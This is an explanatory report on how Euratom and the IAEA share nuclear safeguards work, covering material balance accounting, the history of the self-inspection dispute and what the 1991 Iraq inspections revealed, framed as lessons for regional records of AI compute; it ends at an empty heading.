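# IAEA Independent Conclusions and Euratom's Findings after Iraq, and What They Imply for Regional AI Compute Records

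## Who keeps the nuclear accounts in the European Union?

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring used to check that nuclear material, chiefly uranium and plutonium, stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna, applies them around the world. In the European Union, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) also applies safeguards, which the European Commission runs from Luxembourg. Plant operators in the EU send their accounts to Euratom, which sends accounts on to the IAEA, and both bodies send inspectors to the plants. The IAEA must still reach its own judgement on whether anyone has diverted material to weapons.

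### Why there are two inspectorates

Euratom's powers in Europe are older than the IAEA's. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957, and it took effect on 1 January 1958. *EURATOM* (2015), a reference sheet from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists Euratom's purposes as creating a common market in nuclear materials, securing the supply of fuel, and ensuring that nobody diverts material from its intended purpose. Operators must tell the Commission about their plants and the material in them. Commission inspectors have access to all relevant places, data and staff anywhere in the Union. If an operator breaks the rules, the Commission can impose sanctions ranging from a published warning to withdrawal of the material.

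Euratom tests whether nuclear material is used for its "intended purpose", which is stricter in one respect than testing whether it is used for weapons. An operator who declares uranium for one civil use and puts it to another fails Euratom's test even if no one is building a bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970. Article III(1) requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, so that the IAEA can verify that no nuclear material goes into weapons. The European signatories had already given common institutions the legal authority to inspect their plants. Article III(4) lets states conclude their safeguards agreements individually or together. When the Community's members signed the treaty, they announced that they would want a joint agreement, and that it must leave their rights and obligations under Euratom unchanged.

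Seven states, Euratom and the IAEA signed the resulting agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Under its preamble, published in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/193* (1973), the Community must satisfy itself that material in its members' territories does not go to weapons, while the IAEA must assure the international community that effective safeguards are in place. A government in Asia or Africa has no say over Euratom's inspectors and would have little reason to trust a body that the inspected states themselves set up. The Europeans did not want to dismantle a working system backed by law, so both inspectorates stayed. The parties promised to avoid unnecessary duplication, and the agreement obliges the IAEA to make full use of Euratom's system while also taking its own measurements.

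The agreement took effect in February 1977 and now covers 26 EU states. France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, has a separate agreement dating from 1978, and the IAEA's conclusions about it are much narrower. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that the IAEA's statement for 2024 on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states covered only material in selected facilities where it had applied safeguards. The 26 states are therefore the better test of how the IAEA and Euratom divide the work.

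### One entry, from the plant to Vienna

The basic unit of the accounts is the material balance area. It is all or part of a plant, or occasionally a place outside one, with boundaries drawn so that staff can determine how much nuclear material crosses them in each transfer and how much is inside when they take stock. The agreement requires records for each area.

Suppose a plant making plutonium fuel receives 50.0 kg of plutonium on 10 March. The operator's staff identify the batch and record its weight, its isotopic composition, the date and the area it came from. They also record the source data, meaning the weighings and laboratory results they used to calculate the weight. They keep the account in grams, so the entry reads 50,000.

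*Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (European Commission, 2025) sets the operator's deadlines. For each area, the operator must send an inventory change report within 15 days of the end of the month, so the report of the March receipt must reach the Commission by 15 April. If nothing changed during the month, the operator must still send a report that carries the old balance forward. The regulation has applied since July 2025. It replaces one from 2005 that had become less effective as technology and the industry changed, according to a European Commission notice (2025). But VATESI, the Lithuanian nuclear regulator, lists the 2005 reporting forms as valid until 16 October 2028.

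Articles 6 to 8 of the Protocol to the 1973 agreement govern what happens next:

- Under Article 6, Euratom collects the operators' reports, keeps centralised accounts from them, and carries out "technical and accounting control and analysis".
- Under Article 7, once it has done so, it produces inventory change reports and gives them to the IAEA every month.
- Under Article 8, it also sends the IAEA the results of each stocktaking, as often as the plants take stock.

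Centralised accounts let Euratom make a check that no single operator can. If the plutonium came from another plant in the EU, that plant has reported a shipment, and Euratom can compare the shipper's weight with the receiver's. Any gap is recorded on its own line in the accounts as a shipper/receiver difference. The IAEA then adds the entry to a unified inventory of all the material under the agreement. Twice a year, the IAEA sends Euratom a statement of the book inventory in each area so that the two bodies can reconcile their books. Any correction must identify the entry it replaces.

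Stocktaking produces the other main set of documents. Operators must take a physical inventory every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between inventories. Within 30 days of each one, they send the Commission a list of every batch on hand and a material balance report. Euratom uses the operator's report to produce the accounting report that goes to the IAEA in Vienna. IAEA inspectors may examine the operator's own records at the plant, but the agency regularly receives its figures through Euratom in Luxembourg.

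### Striking a balance

The material balance report sets two quantities side by side. The book inventory is the last physical inventory plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. The physical inventory is the sum of what staff measure, or estimate from measurements, on the day of the stocktaking. The gap between the two is material unaccounted for, or MUF. For the fuel plant, a year's figures might look like this:

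| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Physical inventory at the start | 100.0 |
| Received | +50.0 |
| Shipped | −48.0 |
| Book inventory at the end | 102.0 |
| Physical inventory at the end | 101.6 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0.4 |

MUF = (100.0 + 50.0 − 48.0) − 101.6 = 0.4 kg. The sign depends on which definition is used. The 1973 agreement puts the book inventory first, while the 2025 regulation puts the physical inventory first, which, read literally, would make the result −0.4 kg.

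Has anyone taken 400 grams of plutonium? The figure alone gives no answer. Each of the four measured quantities in the table has some error, and the errors carry over into the difference. Assume, purely for illustration, that each quantity has a standard uncertainty of 0.2 per cent and that the errors are independent. The uncertainty of the balance is then the square root of the sum of the squares:

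σ = √(0.200² + 0.100² + 0.096² + 0.203²) ≈ 0.32 kg

If the plant had lost nothing, MUF would still fall between about −0.63 and +0.63 kg in roughly 95 balances out of 100 (two standard uncertainties either way), so a result of 0.4 kg would be unremarkable. If the plant measured four times as well, to 0.05 per cent, the uncertainty would shrink to 0.08 kg. The same 0.4 kg would then be five times the uncertainty and would need an explanation. With instruments good only to 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 1.6 kg, and even a loss of two or three kilograms could be mistaken for measurement error. This is why Article 30 of the IAEA's 1973 text calls for the amount of MUF in each area together with "the limits of accuracy".

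The European Commission's regulation requires operators to keep separate estimates for random and systematic errors. A random error changes from one weighing to the next, so much of it cancels out over hundreds of batches. A systematic error, such as a scale reading 0.1 per cent high, affects every batch, so weighing more batches does not reduce it. It may largely cancel out, though, if the same scale also weighs what leaves the plant.

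This is harder at much larger plants. One might receive 5,000 kg of plutonium in a year and ship the same amount, with an uncertainty of 0.2 per cent on each yearly total. That is 10 kg on the receipts and 10 kg on the shipments, or about 14 kg combined, not including uncertainty in the stock. An operator could remove enough plutonium for a bomb without making the balance look unusual. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls this "diversion into MUF" and lists it among the ways to hide a theft at plants that handle material in bulk.

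A small MUF can mislead in another way. In the fuel plant example, the operator could take 2.0 kg and hide it by recording shipments of 50.0 kg when only 48.0 kg left. The book inventory would fall to 100.0 kg and the physical inventory to 99.6 kg, so MUF would still be 0.4 kg even though the shipment record is false. Euratom might catch this by comparing the recorded shipment with what the receiving plant measured, as long as that plant is honest and both plants' books are in the same place. An inspector who measures the shipment would catch it without trusting either operator. Much of the later argument over what the IAEA must measure for itself concerns this weakness of accounts.

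### How much, and how soon

Article 28 states that the agreement's objective is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Both quoted phrases now have numerical values.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The IAEA's glossary sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium of lower enrichment, which needs further work before it could be used in a weapon, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts are not critical masses, and they are larger than what ends up in a device because they allow for losses during manufacture. The fuel plant's 0.4 kg is a twentieth of a significant quantity of plutonium, but losses of that size could add up to a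 full one over several years or across several plants, so inspectors look at a series of balances as well as the latest.

Timeliness depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into weapon parts. The glossary's estimates assume that the conversion plant already exists and that the other components of the weapon are ready:

| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
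| Pure compounds, and unirradiated mixtures such as plutonium fuel | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months |

The reporting chain is slow compared with these times. The fuel plant's entry of 10 March may reach Luxembourg as late as 15 April, 36 days afterwards, and Vienna later still. A yearly stocktaking is even slower. Yearly balances are suited to detecting what the glossary calls protracted diversion, in which someone removes a little material at a time until it amounts to a significant quantity. To detect an abrupt diversion, in which someone removes that much at once, inspectors need to verify the stock between the yearly inventories. They also rely on seals and cameras, which the agreement treats as "important complementary measures" to material accountancy.

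### Findings and conclusions

Suppose that Euratom's inspectors have checked the fuel plant's records, measured a sample of its stock, and established that 0.4 kg lies within the limits of error. This is a finding, which Euratom establishes from its own accounts and inspections. Article 3 of the agreement requires the IAEA to apply its safeguards so that it can verify the findings of the Community's system. The IAEA then draws conclusions, which Article 90 requires it to report to Euratom. A conclusion is independent if the IAEA reaches it on evidence it has obtained or tested itself, whatever Euratom has found.

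Usage outside the agreement is looser. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), in a paper on safeguards culture, treat findings and conclusions together as one component of the IAEA's system, and the IAEA also uses "finding" in its glossary for results that its own staff reach. Distinguishing the two words is useful in Europe, where two institutions look at the same material.

A state's declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing the state should have declared. The plutonium balance bears only on correctness, and only for an area already on the books. If the same country had a second, undeclared plant, that plant would have no balance area, send no reports and have no MUF to explain, and the declared plant's accounts could still balance to the gram. Inspectors met this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Euratom can do a great deal to establish that the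 books are correct, but completeness is harder for any bookkeeper to establish because the evidence has to come from outside the books.

How can the IAEA reach an independent conclusion about the European Union when it depends on Euratom's accounts and, in part, on Euratom's inspections and measurements? No region today has a compute accountant, a body that would keep records of AI chips and their use. If a region created one, how far could a global verifier of AI agreements rely on its reports?

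## What must the IAEA measure for itself?

Under the 1973 agreement, the IAEA must check Euratom's findings with its own measurements. The agreement does not specify how many, and an attached Protocol lets IAEA inspectors do much of their work by observing Euratom's inspections. This arrangement settled an argument that began in the 1950s over whether a group of countries may inspect itself.

### The objection to self-inspection

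In 1958 the United States agreed to supply Euratom with enriched uranium for a joint reactor programme. Washington normally insisted on outside control over its nuclear exports, but Euratom's members refused inspection by either the Americans or the IAEA. They wanted to protect commercial secrets and keep Soviet nationals on the IAEA's staff out of their plants. According to American records examined in *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001), Max Kohnstamm, a Euratom official, told American diplomats that IAEA inspection would let in neighbours "whom neither of us trust". Jean Monnet, the French diplomat who had campaigned for Euratom, found it "intolerable" that Europe should be under control when the United States, Canada, Britain and the Soviet Union were not. The American negotiators believed that Euratom would rather break off the talks than give in, so they accepted its inspections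 in place of their own.

Sterling Cole, the IAEA's Director General, complained that Washington now sorted countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

The United States kept a right to verify, by scientific methods both sides approved, that Euratom's safeguards were effective. Euratom tried to confine the American reviewers to its headquarters. It kept them away from its records and inspection reports, and it refused visits to compare the material in the plants with the books, on the ground that these infringed its sovereignty. By 1967, Ozga writes, the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not evaluate Euratom's safeguards. This account rests largely on American files, and Euratom's account may differ. Still, after nine years with a right to verify but no right to measure, a friendly outside body could not tell whether Euratom's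 safeguards worked.

The argument became global during negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American draft of August 1965 called for safeguards by the IAEA "or equivalent", which everyone understood to mean Euratom. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, recalled in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the Soviet representative dismissed this as "self-monitoring" in November 1966. The State Department's *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* (1967) supports his account, reporting that Moscow wanted the safeguards article to name the IAEA and leave Euratom out.

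The Soviet Union worried most about a West German bomb, but its position was also self-interested, since it refused inspection of its own civil plants. Soviet officials recognised that France, Belgium and the Netherlands did not want Germany to have nuclear weapons, and so had good reason to want controls on West German plants. This rivalry among Euratom's members is a real argument for trusting it.

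Other governments objected too, for reasons that had little to do with Germany. Japan opposed self-monitoring, and Sweden and Egypt pressed for the same mandatory safeguards in every country without nuclear weapons. William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told President Johnson that Euratom's procedures looked promising but amounted to allies inspecting allies. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said on television that he had no doubts about Euratom's safeguards but did not know how to convince 120 other countries, some of which might form small "families" and inspect themselves. A White House adviser, Spurgeon Keeny, warned of a "Sovatom" and an "Arabatom".

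I find no answer to this argument from precedent in the European side's case. It is stronger than the Soviet argument because it holds even if Euratom is honest and competent.

 If any regional inspectorate could claim exemption from outside checks, a sham one could claim it as well.

According to an IAEA account, Euratom's non-nuclear members, backed by the European Commission, wanted their safeguards to count as equal to the agency's. If West German officials could not avoid inspection, they wanted less of it, with automatic instruments at key points in the fuel cycle replacing some of the inspectors' work.

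### The bookkeeper and the auditor

According to George Bunn, who led the American side in the informal talks with the Soviet delegation, the idea that broke the deadlock came from the deputy director of Foster's agency (Bunn, 2006, in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*). In his account, the IAEA would "verify" that Euratom's system was adequate, much as outside accountants check the work of a company's own bookkeepers from time to time. West Germany and Italy were not persuaded at first, and the American draft of 1967 went to the Geneva conference with the safeguards article left blank.

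In March 1967 the United States proposed that states already under an international safeguards system other than the IAEA's help verify that system's effectiveness. If three years passed without agreement on a method of verification, IAEA safeguards would apply. The West German government rejected the proposal.

Timerbaev then suggested compromise wording. Countries would accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other States", so Euratom's members could negotiate as a group without the treaty naming Euratom. He and Bunn worked on the idea during walks and in a cable car above Lake Geneva. Neither had authority to depart from his instructions, so the Americans reported the text to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. The disguise seems to have held for some time. In October 1967 the American diplomat Robert Schaetzel told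 the European Commission that Washington accepted the "Soviet" draft because Euratom's non-nuclear members could negotiate collectively under it (Schaetzel, 1967, *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel*).

The wording settled who would negotiate, but not what the IAEA would measure. Moscow expected the agency to check Euratom's reports and inspect plants. Euratom's members hoped for much less, and they had bargaining power because they had signed the treaty but held back ratification until the IAEA agreed safeguards standards they could accept. Bunn credits this delay with protecting Euratom's position in the talks on the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Even where the Euratom agreement matches the standard one, Euratom may still have received special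 favours, because its members helped to shape the standard.

### What the agreement requires

The central provision is Article 3(b) of the agreement, which the IAEA published in September 1973. Under it, the agency verifies Euratom's findings "in ascertaining that there has been no diversion", which gives it a larger role than the accountant's in the American analogy. Confirming that Euratom follows sound procedures would not be enough, because the agency checks the findings to establish whether material has been diverted.

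Under the same provision, the IAEA's checking "shall include, inter alia, independent measurements and observations conducted by the Agency". The words "shall include" make measurement compulsory, and "inter alia" means it is one part of the work. The IAEA must also take due account of how effective Euratom's system is.

Articles 74 and 75 allow IAEA inspectors to make independent measurements of all the material under the agreement, check how instruments work and how staff calibrate them, and obtain duplicates of the operator's samples. Inspectors may also ask for extra samples and test laboratories by having them analyse IAEA standard samples of known composition. They may install equipment or attach seals only if the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed working rules that the IAEA and Euratom negotiate, allow it. Article 87 forbids inspectors to operate a plant themselves, so an inspector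 who wants a sample from a tank has to ask the operator to draw it.

The duties to avoid duplication (Article 4) and to make full use of Euratom's system (Article 31) push towards reliance. Neither is peculiar to Europe, as a comparison with the standard agreement shows:

| Subject | Standard agreement, 1972 | Euratom agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings to verify | Those of the state's accounting and control system (paragraph 7) | Those of the Community's safeguards system (Article 3) |
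| The IAEA's own measurements | Compulsory (paragraph 7) | Compulsory, in the same words (Article 3) |
| Credit for the local system | For its "technical effectiveness" (paragraph 7) | For its "effectiveness" (Article 3) |
| Full use of the local system | Required (paragraph 31) | Required (Article 31) |
| Duty to avoid duplication | On the IAEA (paragraph 31) | On the IAEA, Euratom and the states (Article 4) |
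| Reporting of conclusions | In particular by a statement on each material balance area (paragraph 90) | Required, with no form laid down (Article 90) |

The missing word "technical" may matter. A national accounting office earns credit for its measurements and paperwork. Euratom could also claim credit for its legal powers and multinational inspectors, although the agreement does not say so explicitly. The change to Article 90 matters less than it seems to, because Article 30 still requires the IAEA to work out the MUF for each area, even though it need not send Euratom a statement on every one.

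Under Article 19, the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, may act if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that nobody has diverted material. It may then report the matter under the agency's Statute, which can bring it before the UN Security Council. The Board does not have to find that a diversion took place. It must weigh the assurance that safeguards have already provided and give Euratom or the state a reasonable chance to offer reassurance. But the Board can still act even if Euratom has found no problem.

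### How the Protocol narrows the IAEA's work

Most of what is special about Europe is in the Protocol, which has the same legal force as the rest of the agreement.

Article 80 of the main text already sets a ceiling on routine inspections, as the standard agreement does. For a plant that handles plutonium, the most the IAEA may spend in a year is

30 × √E person-days,

where E is the stock or the yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms" (for plutonium, ordinary kilograms). A person-day is one inspector with access to a plant for up to eight hours. The ceiling for any such plant cannot be lower than 450 person-days. A plant with 400 kg of plutonium could therefore receive up to 600 person-days, and one with 1,600 kg up to 1,200. Four times the plutonium brings only twice the inspection.

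Article 13 of the Protocol adds a tighter limit. For each plant, the IAEA and Euratom agree on an estimate of the inspection effort each organisation will need, and they must take Euratom's inspections into account. Under normal conditions, that estimate becomes the "actual maximum".

This limit depends on five conditions, all concerning the quality of what the IAEA receives. The information on Euratom's system and on the plants must remain valid. Euratom must keep sending its reports, coordinate its inspections with the IAEA, and put in the inspection effort it promised for the plant. If Euratom halved its visits, there would no longer be a reason to hold the IAEA to its own estimate. A Liaison Committee of the two bodies would meet to discuss the problem, but Article 25 allows urgent action in the meantime.

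Under Article 14, IAEA inspections take place at the same time as Euratom's, and the agency must limit itself to observing Euratom's inspectors whenever that is enough to achieve its purposes. But if the IAEA can foresee a need to do something else, such as take its own measurements, the two bodies write that activity into the Subsidiary Arrangements. If the need arises unexpectedly, IAEA inspectors may go beyond observation "where they find this to be essential and urgent" and could not otherwise achieve the purpose of the inspection. The inspectors on the spot make that judgement, and they do not need Euratom's consent.

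The IAEA also relies on Euratom's information to choose which inspections to attend. Under Article 17, Euratom gives it an advance list of the items due for inspection, based on what the operator has reported. Afterwards, Euratom sends the IAEA its working papers for the inspections the IAEA attended and inspection reports for the others.

Article 22 covers sampling. The IAEA's samples come from the same randomly selected batches as Euratom's, and inspectors take both sets together. An invented example shows what this costs. Suppose that a store holds 100 cans of plutonium oxide, someone has emptied five of them, and measuring a can always reveals whether it is empty. Euratom picks ten cans at random. The chance that it picks at least one empty can is

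1 − C(90,5)/C(100,5) ≈ 0.42,

where C(n,5) is the number of ways to choose five cans out of n. If the IAEA measures the same ten, the chance is still 42 per cent. If it picks ten others at random, the two bodies cover twenty cans between them and the chance rises to 68 per cent.

Measuring the same can twice can expose a faulty instrument or a false entry by one of the inspectors, but it does not extend the search. The article permits the IAEA to sample separately only by prior agreement and only where this keeps its inspection effort at the lowest practical level. Suspicion is not among the listed grounds, so a suspicious inspector would have to use the exception for essential and urgent activities in Article 14.

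### Observation and joint teams

Under the Protocol, the IAEA therefore observed Euratom's measurements by default. A Euratom inspector weighed the can or took the sample while an IAEA inspector watched. The IAEA inspector could judge whether the scale was properly calibrated and whether the sample was representative, but did not make a separate measurement.

That proved too little for the most sensitive plants. In September 1977, seven months after the agreement took effect, the Council of Ministers approved a second regime, the joint team. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements" Supplementing the Agreement* (1979) describes most fully how the teams were to work. The draft concerned Britain, which had nuclear weapons and had voluntarily offered its civil plants for inspection, but the Commission expected the same practical results as under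 the 1973 agreement. Because it is a draft, it is evidence of how the teams were designed, not of what inspectors did day to day.

Joint teams were for enrichment plants, reprocessing plants, plants that used significant amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and others by mutual agreement. Inspectors from both bodies shared the work, in such a way that each organisation would have all the information it needed "to draw its own independent conclusion". The rules for doing this were quite specific:

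- The team divided up the tasks itself and had no chief. If a task needed more than one inspector, both bodies took part. If it needed only one, any member of the team could do it.
- The inspectors recorded their data on a common set of working papers, reviewed them together, and gave each organisation an identical copy.
- They planned the sampling jointly, but each body could analyse samples itself where it needed to.
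- Where both wanted a seal, the team attached a single agreed one. Until there was a seal that both accepted, they could use separate ones.
- Requests to the operator normally went through the Euratom inspector, and the IAEA inspector came along whenever the agency thought it necessary.

Under this arrangement, IAEA inspectors made measurements themselves instead of only observing. But when a Euratom inspector did a one-person task alone, the IAEA received a copy of a measurement that none of its staff had witnessed. Whether a conclusion based on such data is still independent depends on how the IAEA tests the data.

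The draft also gave the IAEA almost as much staff time as Euratom. For a plant making 300 kg of plutonium into fuel each year, it planned 530 person-days for Euratom and 500 for the IAEA, close to the 520 that the formula in Article 80 would allow. Joint work at these plants was meant to spare the operator duplicate requests from two sets of inspectors, and it did little to reduce the IAEA's presence.

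The terms were also hard to change. The rules for calculating inspection effort under the 1973 agreement dated from 1971 and 1972. The two bodies were supposed to review them as technology and experience developed, but had not done so by 1979. The European Commission explained that an update might endanger the "delicate compromises" it had reached with the IAEA after long and difficult discussions, so it wrote a new set of rules for Britain and left the old ones alone. Observation and joint teams lasted until 1992, when the New Partnership Approach replaced them.

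### Reading the agreement both ways

A lawyer for Euratom could make a good case that the IAEA should rely heavily on Euratom's work. Article 3 calls for measurements and observations "in accordance with the procedures specified in this Agreement", and the Protocol, which is part of the agreement, specifies observation wherever observation is enough. Article 75 entitles inspectors to watch sampling and calibration. On this reading, an IAEA inspector who watches a Euratom inspector weigh a can has made an independent observation, and a modest number of the agency's own measurements will satisfy Article 3. Euratom also keeps the records but does not run the plants under inspection, its inspectors come from several countries, and it can punish operators who break the rules.

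The IAEA's argument would start with the words "shall include" in Article 3, which requires measurements as well as observations. An inspector cannot measure by watching. Under its own first article, the Protocol "amplifies" the agreement, so it would be strange to read it as cancelling one of the agreement's main obligations. The duty to observe also lapses when observation is not enough.

Article 81 seems to supply the best argument on this side. It lists the grounds on which the IAEA may adjust its inspections at a plant, including Euratom's effectiveness. The criteria for effectiveness include whether Euratom's reports agree with the IAEA's "independent verification", and the size and accuracy of MUF "as verified by the Agency". The IAEA cannot make that comparison without results of its own. Even if Euratom qualifies for lighter inspection, the IAEA has to keep measuring to know whether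 it still does.

The IAEA's lawyer is right that the agency must take some measurements itself, because Euratom's figures can never be the whole of the evidence, however good its system is. Euratom's lawyer has the stronger argument about how much the IAEA must measure, because the agreement limits it to the least inspection that will do the job and gives Euratom a say in estimating how much that is. The IAEA draws the conclusions. Euratom can comment, supply data and accompany the inspectors, but Article 90 refers to the conclusions that the IAEA has drawn, and Euratom has no vote on them.

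The agreement does not say how many measurements the IAEA must make at a given plant, or when observation is no longer enough. If the IAEA and Euratom could not settle a dispute over this by negotiation, it could go to five arbitrators, two from each side and a fifth chosen by those four, whose decision would be binding. Article 22 excludes findings by the IAEA's Board under Article 19, so Euratom could take the IAEA to arbitration over the number of inspections, but not over a Board finding that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

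Another difficulty affected IAEA inspectors everywhere, not just in Euratom states. Article 2 gives the IAEA the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities. For routine inspections, though, Article 76 limits its inspectors to the records and to "strategic points" that the parties have specified for each plant. The standard agreement contains the same limit. An undeclared plant would have no strategic points to visit.

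## What did Iraq show about declared accounts?

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and concluded a standard safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1972. IAEA inspectors checked its declared nuclear facilities regularly until the Gulf War. In a written answer to the British Parliament in November 1991, the minister Douglas Hogg said that the agency's reports had not indicated any significant diversion of material under safeguards, but that Iraq had got round safeguards in trying to develop nuclear weapons (Hansard 1991). Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General at the time, wrote in his memoir that the news of Iraq's secret uranium enrichment "shook the world" (quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*).

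The inspectors had been right about Iraq's declared fuel, which was all still there after the war. Most of the weapons programme used uranium and buildings that Iraq had never declared.

### What inspectors found in 1991

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare its weapons-usable nuclear material and everything connected with it. It also had to open its declared sites, and any others chosen by a new UN Special Commission, to the IAEA. This was far more access than an ordinary safeguards agreement gives inspectors.

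On 18 April Iraq replied that it had nothing to declare. Nine days later it listed some material and facilities, according to the agency's chronology of events, *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (IAEA, 1991). The list did not include the enrichment plants.

The first inspection team arrived on 14 May. Thorne (1992), who led a later team, described its work in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. At the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, the inspectors soon found most of the reactor fuel that had been under safeguards before the war. Elsewhere on the site, they found that someone had stripped the bombed buildings of equipment, burned records and scattered debris to hide traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, another suspected site, they noticed an electricity supply far too large for a factory that supposedly made transformers.

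The breakthrough came from outside the inspections, when reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had gone. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes by sending a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve than uranium-238. The United States had used calutrons in its wartime bomb project, and experts who had worked on them studied the first team's photographs of the buildings at Tarmiya.

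On 28 June Iraqi guards stopped the second team at the gates of a military camp. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a substantial enrichment programme, and on 18 July the IAEA's Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. According to the Australian governor, this was the first such case in the history of the treaty.

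Iraq acknowledged nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Thorne wrote that some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so 400 tonnes contains about 2,800 kg of uranium-235, or about 37 significant quantities.

The French governor gave the Board a shorter list on 12 September. The IAEA published the record of that meeting under the same title as its chronology. He counted about 100 tonnes of natural uranium as dioxide and 2.5 tonnes as tetrachloride, the feed material for calutrons. Purity probably explains part of the difference, because states must fully account only for uranium pure enough to make into fuel or enrich. He also listed about 500 grams of uranium hexafluoride enriched to an average of 4 per cent. Hexafluoride is about two-thirds uranium by weight,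 so this contained only about 14 grams of uranium-235.

Iraq had therefore spent a great deal on plants that had produced little, and it is uncertain how soon they would have produced more. A United Nations report on the inspection of July and August 1991 put Tarmiya at the first stage of industrial production. *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of official reports by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), estimates that Tarmiya and an unfinished twin plant at Ash Sharqat could each have made enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year, but that neither would have been operational before 1992 or 1993. In 1996, however, the IAEA judged that the calutron plant had still been years from completion in January 1991.

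### Plutonium in a safeguarded reactor

Iraq had also made plutonium in the IRT-5000, a declared research reactor at Tuwaitha that IAEA inspectors visited. Iraqi staff made fuel from undeclared uranium, irradiated it in the reactor and separated the plutonium chemically. In the case the French governor described, they irradiated 46 pins containing about 11 kg of uranium and obtained 3 grams of plutonium. Thorne gives a total of six grams. Another FAS digest, *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, gives about five, from three rounds of separation. Even six grams is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity.

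Iraq told the Board that such a small amount, made on an experimental scale, was insignificant. The German governor answered that the agency might well have exempted three grams from safeguards if Iraq had reported them, but Iraq had not. Iraq's representative had also argued that IAEA staff knew what the reactor could do and should have asked its operators to record the irradiation, which would make inspectors responsible for whatever operators leave out.

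Iraq made only a few grams of plutonium, partly because it was still learning. The IAEA's system aimed to detect the loss of kilograms, and because Iraq used undeclared uranium, no declared fuel was missing. To catch this, inspectors would have needed to find out how the reactor was being used between their visits, for example by comparing its operating history with camera recordings or by taking samples in the laboratories where Iraq separated the plutonium.

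### The fuel that Iraq meant to take

Inspectors learned of Iraq's most direct attempt at a bomb only in 1995. That August Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen Iraq's weapons programme, left for Jordan, and Iraq handed over a large collection of documents. The documents described a crash programme to build a weapon from the highly enriched uranium in Iraq's research reactor fuel, all of which was under IAEA safeguards. *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (IAEA, 1996) dates the plan to August or September 1990, just after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

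FAS gives the following stock for April 1991, based on IAEA figures:

| Fuel | Enrichment | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, for the IRT-5000 reactor | 80% | 10.97 |
| Fresh, for the IRT-5000 reactor | 36% | 1.27 |
| Fresh, for the French-supplied Tammuz-2 reactor | 93% | 0.37 |
| Irradiated | 93% | 35.58 |

The fresh fuel held 12.6 kg of uranium-235, about half a significant quantity. The irradiated fuel brought the total to about 48 kg, nearly two significant quantities. Iraq planned to dissolve both kinds, further enrich part of the uranium in a specially built cascade of 50 centrifuges, and turn the product into metal. The IAEA concluded that success would have given Iraq enough material for one low-yield device by the end of 1991. Iraqi scientists thought they could not have assembled the device before the end of 1992.

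Bombing in January 1991 destroyed the equipment Iraq needed for its plan. Inspectors accounted for all the safeguarded fuel after the war, although Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated part off the site during the air raids and buried it in pits on farmland. Blix told the Security Council in October 1995 that respect for the law was not why the fuel was still intact. He called the plan itself a violation of Iraq's obligations.

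According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq admitted that it had meant to divert the fuel after the IAEA's routine inspection of November 1990. Inspectors came twice a year, so their next visit would have been due around May 1991. By the IAEA's estimates of conversion times, a country with its conversion plant ready could have made weapon parts between two visits. Iraq was not ready, and it had made no practical progress on the centrifuge cascade that the plan called for. On Iraq's own schedule, an inspector counting the fuel in May would have found it missing well before there was a bomb, if Iraq had allowed the inspection.

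### Why the earlier inspections missed the programme

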